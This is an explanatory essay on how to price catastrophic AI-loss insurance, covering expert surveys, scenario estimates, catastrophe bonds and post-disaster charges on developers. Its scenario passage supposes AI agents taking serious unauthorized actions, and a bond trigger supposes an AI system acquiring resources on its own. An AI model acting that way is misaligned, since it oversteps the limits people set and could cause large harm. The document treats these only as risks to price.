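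Experts can be completely honest and still be wrong. Suppose three equally credible experts give probabilities of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent. The expected payment is $1.8 billion using the ordinary average of 2.03 percent, $0.9 billion using the median and $0.7 billion using the geometric average. The ordinary average is the right choice for an expected cost, but it depends heavily on the highest estimate.

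Trout replies that a government agency making its own estimates would face the same ignorance and know less about the developers' systems. A survey would also let developers reveal what they think about the risk without exposing technical secrets. These are fair reasons to use a survey as one input, but they aren't enough to treat its result as a price. Trout himself says the method needs more testing.

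### Building a probability from scenarios

Insurers could instead estimate the probability from its components, as nuclear engineers do. Trout and colleagues start by multiplying severity, probability and usage. Testers who try to break a system can show how much damage it might do, and tests under normal conditions can show how often it fails. These results describe the current system, unlike claims records, which come from older ones.

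Suppose AI agents carry out a billion long tasks a year. One task in a million involves a serious unauthorized action, and one in 100,000 of those actions grows into a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes a year is

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01.

Usage records could supply the first number, and tests could give a rough idea of the second. The third has no comparable source. If the third number were one in 10,000, the expected number would be 0.1 a year.

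The estimate would also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, by the end of a one-year contract the developers' systems might handle tasks eight times as long as at the start.

Insurers have priced some rare risks reasonably well without much data. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses worldwide. But before September 11, insurers included terrorism coverage in ordinary policies for free. Trout concludes that insurers handle recognized dangers well but do badly with ones they haven't thought of.

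The cyber record is better evidence for the lower layers than for the government's layer, because cyber policies exclude or restrict many catastrophic losses. Trout's nuclear example is closer to the AI case. A 1981 study calculated that insurance premiums implied serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the official estimate for a meltdown was once in 20,000. Trout cites a later analysis that found the insurers' figure more accurate. The worldwide record, about one melted core in 4,000 reactor-years, lies between the two. A premium includes a charge for risk as well as the expected loss, so a probability inferred from it should be too high.

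### AI catastrophe bonds

Investors might supply a price if someone gave them an AI disaster to bet on. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose a way to do this in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). A developer would sell catastrophe bonds, like those the federal flood insurance program sells, and pay investors a yearly coupon. A separate company would hold the investors' money and use it to pay for damage after a specified AI disaster. (Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers profile.)

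Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money each year and want another four to six times that amount for taking the risk. The coupon would be

2% + 4 × 2% = 10 percent

at the low end and 14 percent at the high end. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. The larger figure is about 0.6 percent of the government's layer. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

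Small bonds could still help price the whole layer if they covered the right losses. Suppose investors bought four bonds that paid out when the year's AI losses passed $10 billion, $30 billion, $60 billion and $100 billion, and charged 8, 6, 5 and 4 percent a year for them. Each rate is the price of a dollar of protection at one point in the layer. Averaging the rates between neighboring points gives, in billions of dollars,

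20 × 0.07 + 30 × 0.055 + 40 × 0.045 = 4.85.

The market price of the layer would be about $4.9 billion a year, and the analyst wouldn't need a separate estimate of λ. Recovering the real probability from these prices is harder. A bond with a 12 percent coupon implies an expected loss of 1.7 percent a year if investors want a risk premium of six times the expected loss, and 4 percent if they want a premium of two times.

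The bonds would have to define a disaster precisely. Reti and Weil consider three triggers: a court award, a measurable event such as an AI system gaining access on its own to more than a set amount of resources, and total losses across the industry. Courts are accurate but slow. A measurable event allows fast payment but may not match the actual damage, a problem insurers call basis risk and the OECD also lists as a drawback of catastrophe bonds. An industry total would suit the government's layer best but would do less to reward the safest developer. Developers could also write their own triggers and let investors charge more for vague ones, but nobody could combine the resulting prices because each would refer to a different event.

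Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds would reveal much. Developers know far more about their systems than investors do, so investors could not set a sensible price without an expensive assessment. The bonds are also costly because investors put up the full amount in advance. Reti and Weil accept that the price would depend on outside audits. They propose a safety index that would raise or lower each developer's coupon. This could reward precautions, but the coupon would depend partly on the judgment of whoever produces the index.

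They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might instead dislike an unfamiliar contract or doubt the trigger. The market for cyber catastrophe bonds, probably the closest existing one, is small and unsteady. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reported in September that no new cyber bonds of the usual type sold to large investors had been issued that year, and attributed this to conditions in the wider insurance market.

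Another disadvantage of AI bonds for investors is that an AI catastrophe would probably make AI shares fall on the same day, whereas a hurricane has little to do with share prices. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. The bond's price would then include the cost of that protection, which fair value is supposed to include.

### Harm that no payment can repair

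The contract covers at most $100 billion of damage, and the worst disasters under discussion would cause much more. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion. At $5 million per death, the value CBO used for nuclear accidents, a disaster that killed a million people would count as $5 trillion. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of such a disaster would add $500 million to the expected harm but only $9 million to the government's expected payment.

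Money can't compensate people who have died, and Trout acknowledges that no government could pay for an existential disaster. He argues that a fee charged in advance can still discourage developers from taking the risk, even if no one could ever make a claim.

That argument supports a tax on danger, but the tax wouldn't be an insurance premium, because neither the payers nor the victims would get coverage in return. The right amount would depend on how much society values lives and the survival of future generations, which can't be read from market prices. If Congress charged such a tax, it should keep the tax separate from the fee for the guarantee. Otherwise the budget would show money charged for harm that can't be compensated as if it covered expected claims. For some systems, restricting training or deployment might be better than setting a tax.

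### Which layers can have a price

Insurance against the smallest losses already has a rough price. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of coverage for about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year. That range is narrow enough to use, even though it comes from conversations and much of the premium compensates insurers for uncertainty. Trout expects insurers to refuse coverage much beyond $500 million.

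Between that point and $10 billion, a mutual owned by the developers could collect contributions and adjust them as it learned. Its members would pay for any pricing mistakes, and it could return money it didn't need. The government wouldn't have to value this layer unless it doubted that the mutual could pay.

The estimates are good enough to publish a range and a set of scenarios for the government's own layer, but not to set a single premium. Charging developers after a payout would avoid most of this difficulty. If the government paid the full $90 billion and recovered it over 20 years at 4 percent interest, the developers would owe $6.6 billion a year, or $1.3 billion each if there were five.

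This would work best after a disaster at one developer that left the others in business. Sharing the bill would give the developers a reason to watch each other, but the one at fault should pay more than a fifth. Otherwise it could pass most of the cost of its carelessness to its rivals. After a common shock, all five might be bankrupt or shut down, and a charge on them would raise little. The government could spread the charge over AI's business customers, but many would have played no part in the disaster.

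An advance fee is therefore most useful for common shocks. If a shock that used up the whole layer had a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected payment would be $90 million to $900 million a year, or $18 million to $180 million for each developer. Even a crude fee based on the scale of each developer's operations could be useful. Trout argues that it may do little to make developers more careful but can still discourage them from expanding too fast.
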